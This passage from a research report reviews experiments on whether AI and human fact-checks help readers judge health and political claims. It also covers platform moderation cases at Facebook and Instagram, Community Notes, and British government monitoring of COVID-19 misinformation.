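The tests described so far compare a system's verdicts with labels. To find out whether verdicts help readers, researchers show the verdicts to only some participants and compare how well the two groups tell true claims from false ones. In the best-known experiment, the model caught 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not measurably help readers. Later experiments with other models and displays have found benefits, although readers often followed the model's wrong verdicts as well.

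### ChatGPT and 40 political headlines

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,159 people in the United States for *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024. All participants saw the same 40 real headlines about US politics, half of them true. Because the headlines were not about medicine, the results are only indirect evidence about health claims. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

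Each half had four groups. The control group saw only the headlines. A second group also saw a reply from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) under every headline, and a third could click a button to see the reply. The fourth saw fact-checks written by a person.

ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines. It called only three of them true, called four false, and was unsure about 13.

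The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones they believe. Compared with the control group, discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who always saw ChatGPT's replies and 0.3 points lower among those who could choose whether to see them. Neither difference was statistically significant, and discernment in sharing changed by less than a point. The human-written fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points for belief and 9 points for sharing.

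Three differences besides authorship confound the comparison between human and AI fact-checks. The human-written checks gave the correct verdict for all 40 headlines, while ChatGPT did so for 21. The human-written checks also included whether the publisher was trustworthy, and the researchers collected data from the people who read them in 2024, a year after the rest.

### The cost of false alarms

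DeVerna and colleagues then compared the control group with the group that always saw ChatGPT's replies, grouping the headlines by verdict. They had not planned this analysis, and some rows cover only two to four headlines.

| Headlines | ChatGPT's verdict | Change in belief | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 true | true | no clear change | +11 points |
| 13 true | unsure | no clear change | no clear change |
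| 4 true | false | −13 points | no clear change |
| 2 false | unsure | +9 points | +10 points |
| 18 false | false | no clear change | no clear change |

The two harmful effects on belief involve only six headlines, but they account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points by which discernment fell. The 18 correct "false" verdicts had little effect. The human-written checks hardly changed belief in false headlines either, and most of their benefit came from a 16-point rise in belief in true headlines. ChatGPT was therefore accurate on false headlines, where readers had little to gain, but rarely confirmed true ones, which would have helped them.

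False alarms would matter even more on ordinary posts. If 5% of 10,000 posts were false and ChatGPT performed as it did here, it would correctly flag 450 false posts and wrongly flag 1,900 true ones.

### A newer chatbot with web search

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) found much larger benefits with GPT-5.1, which searched the web before answering. Across two experiments, 705 people rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned the chatbot about each headline and rated their trust again. The researchers built left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the chatbot, and both judged 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the experiment and on whether the headlines were true.

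| Headline and verdict | Average change in trust, first experiment | Average change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts changed trust in the headlines in the right direction, even when people saw the chatbot as politically distant from themselves. No comparison group rated the headlines twice without using the chatbot, so part of the change may come from participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The chatbot also had instructions to cite fact-checking sites where possible, and the researchers had taken the false headlines from such sites, so it would probably do worse on a new rumour.

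For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust about as much as a correct one raised it. To help, a chatbot therefore has to be right about true headlines more often than wrong. GPT-5.1 met this condition, but the ChatGPT of 2023 did not.

The benefit also depends on which verdicts people see. Suppose a system correctly labels 90% of true posts and 90% of false posts, 5% of 10,000 posts are false, and each verdict changes trust as much as it did in the first experiment. If readers see only the "false" verdicts, 450 false posts lose 351 points of trust in total, but 950 true posts lose 912. If readers also see the "true" verdicts, 8,550 true posts gain about 7,950 points. These totals are only a rough guide, because a point of trust in a dangerous falsehood may matter more than a point in an ordinary true post, but they suggest that a system that never confirms true posts loses most of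 its possible benefit.

### Explanations that sound right

Chatbots usually explain their verdicts, which could help readers notice mistakes. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* with 80 paid online workers, who each judged 20 difficult, non-medical claims about subjects on Wikipedia. For each claim, GPT-3.5 read ten retrieved passages and wrote an explanation, and 78% of the explanations reached the correct verdict.

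People were 59% accurate without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanations. They took about one minute per claim with the explanations and two and a half with the passages. But anyone who had copied ChatGPT's verdicts would have been 78% accurate, so on average readers did not improve on the model's accuracy.

The averages hide a large difference between correct and incorrect explanations:

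| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Over-reliance means following a model when it is wrong. Some participants said an explanation convinced them because it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Participants who resisted a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself.

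Compared with passages, an explanation raises readers' accuracy by 8 points when it is right and lowers it by 19 when it is wrong. As a rough estimate, explanations are therefore more useful than passages when the model is right more than about 70% of the time, assuming readers respond the same way at other levels of model accuracy. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, only slightly above that threshold, so the two kinds of help came out nearly equal. Explanations from a more accurate model should help readers more on average, but its remaining errors could be just as persuasive.

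*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) later found the same problem among people checking information that an AI tool had extracted from documents. The model's explanations let participants check quickly but made them less likely to notice errors.

### Experiments on health claims

The closest health equivalent is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and had them judge Check-COVID claims that are hard for non-experts. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds. In others, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side, so it was right about half the time.

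Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with gains of about 7 points in both groups. With a single adviser, accuracy fell slightly overall, from 61.4% to 60.0%. According to the published breakdown, accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser was right and fell from 61% to 37% when the adviser was wrong, much as in the experiment by Si and colleagues.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate is the better method, but they compared it with an adviser that was right only half the time, which few people would use. An adviser that people followed to the same extent would match debate if it was right about 70% of the time. GPT-4o-mini has exceeded that accuracy on Check-COVID when given the evidence, although on a broader selection of claims. Debate is most useful when nobody knows how reliable the model is, but it takes effort, with a session lasting about 11 minutes.

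*Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) tested how a wrong AI summary in search results affects people's answers to medical questions. Each of 261 people answered one of three questions, such as whether traction (stretching the spine) helps lower back pain. Of those who saw only ordinary search results, 65.9% answered correctly, compared with 43.2% of those who also saw an AI summary that the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer. Average confidence was about 5.3 on a seven-point scale in both groups.

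A third group saw the wrong summary but also had a chatbot that taught them how to check sources without answering the question. This group was 52.2% accurate. Bink and colleagues say it matched the group with ordinary results, but the two groups were 14 points apart and the difference only narrowly missed significance on a strict test, so the evidence that they were equal is weak. No group saw a correct summary, so the experiment could not measure how much correct summaries help.

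Longer conversations can change firmly held beliefs. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment with 554 people in the US and UK who had negative views of COVID-19 vaccines. Participants described a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it for three rounds with Claude Sonnet 4, which had instructions to argue against it, while a control group talked to the model about the fire service.

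Confidence fell by 7 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI and rose by 1 point in the control group. It fell by about 13 points among people who thought they were talking to a human, although the same model wrote the replies. The researchers excluded 87 participants who doubted that their partner was human, which may have made that group more trusting. They measured belief right after the conversation, so the effect may not last.

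The model argued against every theory, so this is stronger evidence that it can persuade people than that it improves their judgement. He and colleagues cite a preliminary study in which language models increased belief in conspiracy theories as effectively as they reduced it.

It is also unclear whether chatbots do better than ordinary health information. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials and Parental HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2025) reports a randomised trial with parents deciding about the vaccine against human papillomavirus. The trial found no significant difference between either of its two chatbots and public health materials in how many parents wanted follow-up information, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a useful difference.

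AI fact-checks may also help corrections spread. In an experiment by Sun and Pan, described in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, 754 people were more willing to share a correction presented as an AI or human fact-check than one presented as a simple rebuttal. This result doesn't show whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate.

### Readers who choose whether to look

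In most of these experiments, participants had to see the AI's answer. When DeVerna and colleagues made viewing it optional, about half of the participants opened nearly all the fact-checks, and the rest opened only a few. People believed false headlines far more often when they had opened the fact-check than when they had not. The gap was 29 points even for headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false.

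Participants chose which fact-checks to open, so we can't conclude that the fact-checks caused this. They may have looked up headlines they already believed, hoping for confirmation, and then ignored the answer. The comparison between the randomly assigned optional and control groups is more reliable, and it showed almost no effect on discernment.

People also choose their fact-checker. In the second experiment by He and colleagues, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of about 1.56 million English-language fact-checking requests that users of the social network X made to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Some users seemed to be mocking the poster rather than asking sincerely. Users also choose which posts to ask about, so the share of false claims and the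 readers' starting beliefs will differ from those in an experiment that assigns headlines at random.

Few people check an AI's sources. In the search experiment, 85% of people who saw only ordinary results opened at least one page, compared with 64% of those who also saw the AI summary. Across all groups, people who opened a page were right 62% of the time and those who didn't were right 40% of the time, although this may be because more careful people are more likely to click.

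Putting the evidence on the same screen as the verdict seems to help readers check it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people reviewed an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two evidence documents one click away. Nearly two thirds opened both documents for every claim, whereas only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies followed external links. Participants accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Warren and colleagues credit access to evidence with limiting over-reliance on the AI, but every group had that access, so the experiment cannot show how much difference it made.

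### Telling readers that the system is unsure

An honest "not enough information" verdict can still mislead readers. When ChatGPT was unsure about false headlines, belief in them rose by 9 points. Its uncertain replies often began with "It is possible that", which a reader might take as mild support. This result comes from only two headlines. But GPT-5.1's "unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in false headlines in both experiments. They also lowered trust in true headlines in one experiment and raised it slightly in the other. Readers may be responding to the wording as much as to the verdict, so developers should test the exact sentence they plan to display.

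Human fact-checks, too, can push uncertain readers towards believing a false story. *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers’ false beliefs?* studied young people in China and found that a fact-check of one false story moved 41% of participants away from believing it and 14% towards believing it. Most of that 14% had been uncertain before.

A percentage can be just as hard to interpret as a phrase, even though it looks more precise. One verdict in the experiment by Warren and colleagues was "False", with a certainty of 31%. The researchers had calculated this number from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. If the system had only two verdicts to choose from, the number could not have been the probability that the verdict was right, because the more probable verdict would have had a probability of at least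 50%.

Participants accepted 63% of high-certainty verdicts and 47% of low-certainty ones. The researchers had balanced the materials so that certainty was unrelated to whether a verdict was correct, so higher certainty made people more likely to accept both good and bad advice. Explaining in words why the system was uncertain did not significantly change how often people followed wrong advice. Showing certainty can help only if the system is right more often when it reports high certainty, and developers need to check this on the kinds of claims their readers will submit.

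## Facebook's COVID-19 labels and removals

In 2020, Facebook used software to find copies of content that fact-checkers had rated false, so one verdict could apply to thousands of posts. A wrong verdict could therefore reach more people than in the reader experiments, where it reached at most a few thousand. People made most of the judgments about truth, and the software mainly checked whether two posts were the same.

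### How one fact-check spread to thousands of posts

By April 2020, Facebook (whose parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021) was working with more than 60 fact-checking organisations. Lead Stories' *Context Matters* (2022) describes how the arrangement works for one American partner. Meta pays Lead Stories and gives it lists of posts that software or users have flagged as possibly false. Lead Stories decides what to check, publishes an article and enters a rating, such as "false", "partly false" or "missing context".

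Facebook's *Using AI to detect COVID-19 misinformation and exploitative content* (2020) describes SimSearchNet, a neural network that finds near-copies of images that fact-checkers have rated. It converts each image into a compact numerical form and compares it with a database of the rated images. The system ran on every image uploaded to Facebook and Instagram, billions a day. When it found a near-copy, Facebook could add the warning label without another human check.

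Near-copies of false images are hard to identify. A screenshot of a false image has different pixels but the same content, while an image with the same picture and a different banner may contain nothing false. An improved version of the matching system later in 2020 handled crops, blurs and screenshots better, and also compared the text in images. Facebook's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020) describes the system's precision as extremely high but gives no figure. Even a small error rate matters because the system checks billions of images a day. If it wrongly matched one harmless image in a million, it would mislabel about 1,000 for every billion it checked.

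Facebook was more cautious when a claim was reworded, for example from "masks are dangerous" to "face coverings are not safe". It used other software to look for posts with the same meaning, but fact-checkers reviewed the matches. Their review was sensible because a small change of wording can reverse a claim, as the negation tests on perplexity showed.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which posts might be false | Facebook's software and users |
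| Which posts to check, and what rating to give | Fact-checkers |
| Whether another image is a near-copy | Software |
| Whether a reworded post makes the same claim | Software suggested matches and fact-checkers reviewed them |
| Which claims to remove altogether | Facebook, relying on health authorities |

Facebook put warnings on about 40 million posts in March 2020, based on about 4,000 fact-check articles, according to Rosen, its vice president for integrity. In April, it put warnings on about 50 million posts, based on about 7,500 articles. Each article led to warnings on an average of about 10,000 posts in March and 6,700 in April. If 1% of the March articles had been wrong, and each had led to the average number of warnings, Facebook would have mislabelled about 400,000 posts.

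Rosen also reports that people who saw a warning did not go on to view the post 95% of the time. Measuring the labels' effect would require the same figure for unlabelled posts, which people also often scroll past. Columbia Journalism Review found 23 instances of a meme about a murder in Chicago and reported that Facebook's matching had failed to recognise versions of it after the Associated Press checked the claim.

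Besides labeling posts, Meta removed 27 million pieces of COVID-19 misinformation between March 2020 and July 2022, according to the Oversight Board, a panel that Meta funds to review its decisions. The list of claims to remove had grown to about 80. Meta restored 1.3 million of the removed items, or about 5%, on appeal. Many users never appeal, so this share is not an error rate. It also doesn't reflect mistakes in the list itself, such as the inclusion of the laboratory-origin claim, which Facebook stopped removing in May 2021.

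The removals also probably did not reduce the audience for anti-vaccine material. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (2023) compared trends before and after the policies began. Facebook removed some anti-vaccine content, along with some pro-vaccine content, but overall engagement with anti-vaccine content did not fall, and the anti-vaccine content that remained became more misinformative.

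### Cochrane's Instagram account

The organisation Cochrane reviews medical evidence, and many health guidelines rely on its work. In late 2021, Instagram, which Meta also owns, stopped users from tagging Cochrane's account. In a notice, Instagram accused the account of repeatedly breaking its rules on false content about COVID-19 or vaccines, according to Cochrane's *Trusted information needs to be protected on social media*.

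Accounts of the restriction on Cochrane differ on its dates. Cochrane said in a statement that it began in November and lasted "a few weeks", but a Cochrane spokesperson told Coombes and Davies (2022), in *Facebook versus the BMJ*, that it lasted two weeks in October. The dates in Miller (2021), *Lead Stories' Response To BMJ Open Letter*, fit the November version better. Lead Stories, which had no part in the restriction, thought it was probably wrong and alerted Meta on 10 November. The problem appeared to be resolved by 23 November.

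Cochrane says it is unclear whether Instagram's algorithm or people abusing the reporting system caused the restriction. Its spokesperson suspected that users had reported Cochrane over a review of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that some people promoted as a COVID-19 treatment, and added that automation sometimes makes mistakes. Meta restored normal service but gave Cochrane no explanation. The case is therefore good evidence that Meta restricted a reliable source, but not that an automated system made the mistake.

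Other platforms made similar mistakes. Cochrane's *While guarding against misinformation on social media* reports that Twitter tagged a tweet about an award for Cochrane's hydroxychloroquine review as misleading, and that YouTube removed a webinar on ivermectin research but restored it on appeal. Instagram had also removed a post about the ivermectin review. Cochrane dates that removal to August 2021 in this statement but to "recent days" in the earlier one, from about February 2022. All these posts concerned drugs that feature in many false claims. Either a classifier that had learned to associate the drugs' names with falsehood or a hurried moderator could make such errors.

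### The label on The BMJ's investigation

The decision against *The BMJ*, a British medical journal, is much easier to trace. On 2 November 2021, the journal published an investigation into Ventavia, a contractor that ran three of the 153 sites in the main trial of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. Brook Jackson, who had worked there for two weeks, alleged that Ventavia had falsified data, been slow to follow up side effects and revealed which patients had received the vaccine.

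On 10 November, readers began to see a "missing context" label on posts that linked to the investigation. One of these readers was Howard Kaplan, a retired dentist who had shared the link in a private group a week earlier. The label led to Lead Stories' *British Medical Journal Did Not Reveal Disqualifying And Ignored Reports Of Flaws* (2021). Facebook may have used software to find the links, but people at Lead Stories chose the investigation, wrote the fact-check and picked the rating.

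Lead Stories rejected the claim that the flaws disqualify the trial's results. Much of the dispute arises because *The BMJ* had not made that claim in the article that received the label. Many people who shared the article had misread it that way. Lead Stories cites a French politician who wanted the vaccine suspended and posts accusing Pfizer of fraud.

Lead Stories had reasonable grounds for adding context. The headline did not mention that the allegations concerned only 2% of the trial sites, and the journal had not asked Ventavia or Pfizer for comment before publishing. Pfizer told Lead Stories that it had investigated a complaint in 2020 and found nothing that would invalidate the data. Other parts of the fact-check are harder to defend. Lead Stories called the journal a "news blog", used a web address containing "hoax-alert" and discussed Jackson's tweets about vaccine policy, which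 have no bearing on whether Ventavia mishandled data.

Miller says that "missing context" is the lightest rating and does not affect a post's visibility. But Coombes and Davies report that some readers could not share the article at all, and that Facebook warned others about the penalties for repeatedly sharing "false information". The administrators of one group received a notice calling a post with the link "partly false", although Lead Stories had found only that the article might mislead. Lead Stories' editor in chief conceded that Facebook's messages can sound "overly aggressive and scary".

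Datasets can have the same problem. Kolluri and colleagues counted nearly every Poynter rating as false, so under their rule a "missing context" rating would teach a classifier that an article with no identified errors was false.

*The BMJ* asked Lead Stories to withdraw the fact-check, but it refused. The editors then wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Meta replied that ratings were the fact-checkers' responsibility and that publishers should appeal to them, which in this case meant Lead Stories. In January 2022, readers were still having trouble sharing the investigation, and the journal planned to go to the Oversight Board.

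### A true story can do more damage than a false one

Lead Stories was right that an accurate article can mislead, and the effect can be large. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated this effect for vaccine stories on Facebook in a 2024 paper in *Science*. VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two experiments behind the estimate. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 false items that fact-checkers had debunked, and said before and after whether they would take a COVID-19 vaccine. A single false item lowered that intention by 1.5 percentage points on average. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 10,122 people and 90 widely shared articles.

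The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harms health. Once the researchers took this into account, whether the headline was false made no significant difference.

They then used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links from the first three months of 2021, and combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link. According to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, links that fact-checkers had flagged lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user, while unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, 46 times as much. The flagged links lowered intentions more per view but had only 8.7 million views, compared with 54.9 million for one *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two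 weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination.

The headline was accurate, and the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain. A perfect measure of falseness would give the story a score close to zero, and a system that used that score would correctly let the story pass.

Flagged links had few views partly because Facebook showed them to fewer people, so some of the 46-fold gap may reflect the programme's success. The data also cover only links, leaving out the photos and memes that SimSearchNet was built to match. The experiments measured vaccination intentions immediately after people saw one headline. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) gives an exploratory estimate that up to 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without the sceptical content. A drop of 2.28 percentage points in vaccination intentions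 among 233 million users would be about 5.3 million people, so the estimate presumably allows for people not acting on their intentions.

Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, proposes a way to choose claims by their likely harm. Harm here means an injury that others can verify, such as damage to health or violence, so a false belief alone does not count. The fact-checker asks three questions:

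- Would the claim, if people believed it, give them a substantially false understanding?
- Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm? One believer may be enough for an attack, while a boycott takes thousands.
- Can those people act on the belief, and do they want to?

These questions distinguish between claims that would get the same falseness score. The illustrative ratings below apply them to claims from earlier in the report and to the *Tribune* headline.

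| Claim | Falseness | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking bleach cures COVID-19 | high | high, even if few people believe it |
| Warm socks and goose fat treat COVID-19 | high | low, unless people use them instead of seeing a doctor |
| A healthy doctor died two weeks after vaccination | low | high, if millions infer that the vaccine killed the doctor |

The first question covers accurate statements that people take out of context, so the model could select the *Tribune* story. Its main danger is that it could equally select *The BMJ*'s investigation. Almost any report of a real vaccine problem will lead someone to a false conclusion, so a platform that acted on potential harm alone could hide news the public needs. Using the model to decide what to check is safer than using it to decide what to remove. Cunliffe-Jones adds that the model can protect false but harmless content from excessive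 regulation.

Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried the model since 2024. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that it helped them focus on more consequential claims. Cunliffe-Jones still wants independent researchers to compare its forecasts with what happened, and says it is a challenge to get different users to apply it consistently. Software could estimate how far a claim has spread, but the text of a post alone does not show who will act on it.

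### How common health misinformation is

Prevalence estimates vary more than a hundredfold, depending on what researchers count. The right-hand column of this table shows what share of flags would be correct if a system caught 95% of false items and wrongly flagged 5% of true ones. It uses the base-rate formula from the opening section.

| What researchers counted | Share | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
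| COVID-19 posts on Facebook that contained misinformation | 32% | 90% |
| Vaccine content on Facebook from questionable general-news sources | about 10% | 68% |
| Views of vaccine links from low-credibility sites | 5.1% | 51% |
| Views of vaccine links that fact-checkers had flagged | 0.3% | 5% |

The top figure comes from *The COVID-19 Infodemic*, which found misinformation in 146 posts and gives the share as 22.3%, but its three categories add up to 454 posts, which makes the share 32%. The second comes from *Dynamics and triggers of misinformation on vaccines*, which rates sources rather than individual claims. The other two are from the study by Allen, Watts and Rand. They are based on views, so they reflect what a user was likely to see more than what a scanner would find among new posts. The 0.3% is also a minimum because fact-checkers never looked at most links.

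For a classifier that scanned everything, the base rate would probably be near the bottom of the table. At 0.3%, it would correctly flag 2,850 of every million items and wrongly flag 49,850. If it scanned only posts that users had already reported, the base rate would probably be higher, and a larger share of its flags would be correct. Matching copies avoids much of the problem because the software looks only for copies of items that a person has already judged.

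### Unequal penalties from a neutral rule

Critics have accused these programmes of political bias from the start. Mosleh and colleagues (2024) examined such accusations in *Nature* using 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Twitter later suspended pro-Trump accounts much more often than pro-Biden ones, but the pro-Trump accounts had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This held even when only Republican members of the public rated the sites. Mosleh and colleagues conclude that a politically neutral policy would still penalise one side more.

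Studies that do not depend on fact-checkers or suspensions also found a partisan difference in the same direction. Of the posts that users flagged as misleading on X (formerly Twitter), Republicans wrote 2.3 times as many as Democrats, according to *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025). *Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation* (Rao, Morstatter and Lerman, 2022) found that conservatives on Twitter were more likely both to see and to share COVID-19 misinformation.

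In an invented example of neutral enforcement, two groups write 10,000 posts each, of which 2% are false in the first group and 4.6% in the second. A perfect system would flag 200 posts from the first group and 460 from the second, a ratio of 2.3. A system that correctly classifies 95% of true posts and 95% of false ones would flag 680 and 914, a ratio of only 1.3, because most of its flags are false alarms, which fall almost equally on both groups.

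Comparing the groups' totals is therefore a weak test of bias. A better test compares the share of each group's true posts that the system wrongly flags. For example, a classifier trained on the TruthSeeker2023 data could learn to treat the word "vaccines" as a sign of falsehood, and would then produce more false alarms for whichever group discussed vaccines more.

### From fact-checkers to Community Notes

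When the WHO ended its global COVID-19 emergency in May 2023, Meta concluded that its criteria for removing false claims about COVID-19 at scale no longer applied. Reuters reported soon afterwards that Meta's COVID-19 rules would no longer be in effect globally.

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, a system that X already used. The Oversight Board sharply criticised the wider policy change and urged Meta to assess its possible harms, according to GigaLaw's *Oversight Board Criticizes Meta for Limits on Fact-Checking*.

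Fact-checkers continued to work for Meta in other countries, but not always fast enough. In a case from the Philippines, unrelated to health, Meta put a post in the fact-checking queue, but the queue was so long that nobody checked it. According to the Oversight Board (2026), Meta still ranked the post lower in the feeds of users outside the United States for a time, because signals predicted that it contained misinformation. Software thus reduced the post's audience although no human had judged whether it was true, which is a bigger role than matching copies.

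With Community Notes, users write short corrections and other users rate them. X's published method treats each rating roughly as a sum:

rating ≈ average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The last term accounts for support from people who share the note's outlook. X generally displays a note when the remaining helpfulness score reaches about 0.4, which usually requires approval from people who tend to disagree with each other. The score measures agreement across viewpoints, not falseness, so a correct note on a polarising vaccine claim can fail because one side rejects it.

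Notes on health seem to be accurate. Matthew Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) reported in *JAMA* that about 97% of a sample of 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccines were accurate, but this figure doesn't measure how many false posts never received a note. Full Fact's *Meta Oversight Board thinks Community Notes are inadequate as a standalone solution* reports that the Oversight Board has since raised doubts about delays and the small number of notes that appear. Full Fact is a fact-checking organisation, so it has an interest in the outcome. The Board also warned that notes depend on the reliability of the information around them. A note on vaccines and autism that cited the CDC's rewritten page would have that problem.

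AI could reduce the delays. In July 2025, X began a pilot that lets developers' AI programs submit notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. This nearly reverses Facebook's 2020 arrangement, because software now drafts the judgment and people approve it. The *JAMA* result may not hold for these notes, because its sample predates them. Raters may also miss well-written errors, as many readers of ChatGPT's wrong explanations did in Si and colleagues' experiment.

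## Government use of automated misinformation detection

When a platform wrongly labels a post false, the author loses some of their audience. A government that relies on the same label can also keep a record of the author, pressure several platforms at once or send the police. Governments still have good reasons to monitor false health claims. In early 2020, a rumour linking 5G to COVID-19 led people in Britain to damage mobile phone masts, and ministers feared that callers could not reach the emergency services.

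### Britain's monitoring unit and its contractor

The British government's Counter Disinformation Unit started in 2019 as a temporary team and turned to COVID-19 on 5 March 2020. Storey (2024), a senior civil servant who oversaw the unit, describes its work in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Staff and contractors searched public posts for keywords about public health, public safety or national security. Staff checked whether new claims were false by consulting health service guidance, news sites such as the BBC, and fact-checkers such as Full Fact. Other departments used the findings to plan public messages, and the unit reported some posts to the platforms.

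In January 2021 the unit hired Logically, a British company that combines AI with human fact-checkers. According to Storey, the company's three contracts totalled £1.93 million by August 2023, though the later work also covered the war in Ukraine.

Public accounts of the software are vague. Storey writes that Logically used AI to monitor "narratives". The Daily Telegraph's *Artificial Intelligence firm helped United Kingdom to spy on social media* (2023) reports that the company takes in all public posts on major platforms and uses AI to identify potentially problematic ones. In September 2021, Logically told Parliament that it paired its AI with investigators and a large fact-checking team. Logically has since used a government marketplace to advertise language processing, detection of false information and "take-downs" for £8,000 to £500,000 per unit per month, but that listing is separate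 from the pandemic contract.

None of these accounts mentions a falseness score, a language model or an error rate for the British work. The software may have judged claims or only gathered posts for analysts to read. The marketplace listing offers customers a measure of "accuracy in the form of correct classifications", so the government could probably have asked for such a figure and published it.

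### Criticism in the misinformation reports

Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, began investigating the unit in 2021. The group's staff and several public figures used data protection law to request their own records. Its director presents the results in a statement to the inquiry (Carlo, 2024).

| Recorded item | Who recorded it | Problem with treating it as misinformation |
|---|---|---|
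| Carlo's tweet comparing vaccine passports with compulsory vaccination | Logically | It was an argument about policy |
| A colleague's tweet linking to a petition against vaccine passports on Parliament's website | Logically | Neither the tweet nor the petition discussed the vaccine itself |
| A *Guardian* journalist's thread about Britain staying out of an EU purchasing scheme | An army unit helping the government | The government confirmed that the reporting was correct |

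The army unit called the journalist's thread "malinformation", which it defined as potentially truthful information aimed at causing harm. Logically wrote in its notes that Carlo's tweet "distorts facts" and might break Twitter's rules. Medical papers can't settle whether a vaccine passport amounts to compulsion, so a good claim-detection step would have discarded the tweet.

Logically also recorded posts by Alex de Figueiredo, a statistician who studies confidence in vaccines. Big Brother Watch's *Fact checking the Government's 'fact sheet' on the Counter Disinformation Unit* (2023) reports that he had questioned the need to vaccinate all children. The government's vaccine advisers had at first recommended against offering the vaccine to all teenagers. Nadhim Zahawi, a former minister, told The Daily Telegraph that including de Figueiredo's tweet was probably a mistake.

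The company Logically defended the practice. It told the newspaper that a report may include accurate content if someone could "weaponise" it, and that records released under data protection law often omit the reason for an entry. The second point is fair, but the first means that a post need not be false to be included, so even a perfect fact-checker would not have kept these posts out of the reports. According to the Free Speech Union, a campaign group, Logically did not explain how it decides when a post could be weaponised.

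These examples cannot show how much of the monitoring concerned lawful criticism, because the people who requested records tended to be critics of the government. Storey says criticism of policy was not the unit's focus. Outsiders could not check this, since officials fully rejected 19 of the roughly 20 freedom of information requests made by Big Brother Watch.

A separate media-monitoring team, the Rapid Response Unit, called the broadcaster Julia Hartley-Brewer a "known vaccine sceptic" in a report that went to 64 British officials and to US counter-terrorism staff. She had objected to a newspaper story about unvaccinated pupils missing lessons, but she was vaccinated and often spoke about the benefits of vaccines. The government apologised and admitted the description was inaccurate. There is no evidence that software produced the description, but a stance classifier could easily make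 the same error by treating opposition to a policy as opposition to vaccines.

### Referrals to platforms and the government's answer

In June 2023 the UK government responded to critics in its *Fact Sheet on the CDU and RRU*, saying that the Counter Disinformation Unit had never monitored individuals and did not monitor political debate. The claim about individuals is defensible, at least as a description of the rules, because the unit's compliance policy (Counter Disinformation Unit, 2025) forbids staff to use people's names as search terms. The claim about political debate is hard to reconcile with the recorded posts on vaccine passports.

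The fact sheet also said, incorrectly, that the Rapid Response Unit never had any contact with social media companies. In April 2020 a member of that team emailed Facebook to ask for the urgent removal of a courier's post about delivering COVID-19 tests. The team was concerned about privacy and the safety of test centres, not about a false claim.

The Counter Disinformation Unit had "trusted flagger" status, so platforms gave its reports priority. Storey says that a second, more experienced or senior official reviewed every proposed referral, and that staff could not refer posts by journalists or elected politicians. The platforms made the final decision on each referral. Officials settled the wording of the compliance policy only in March 2023, after most of the pandemic work, although Storey says the policy documented existing practice.

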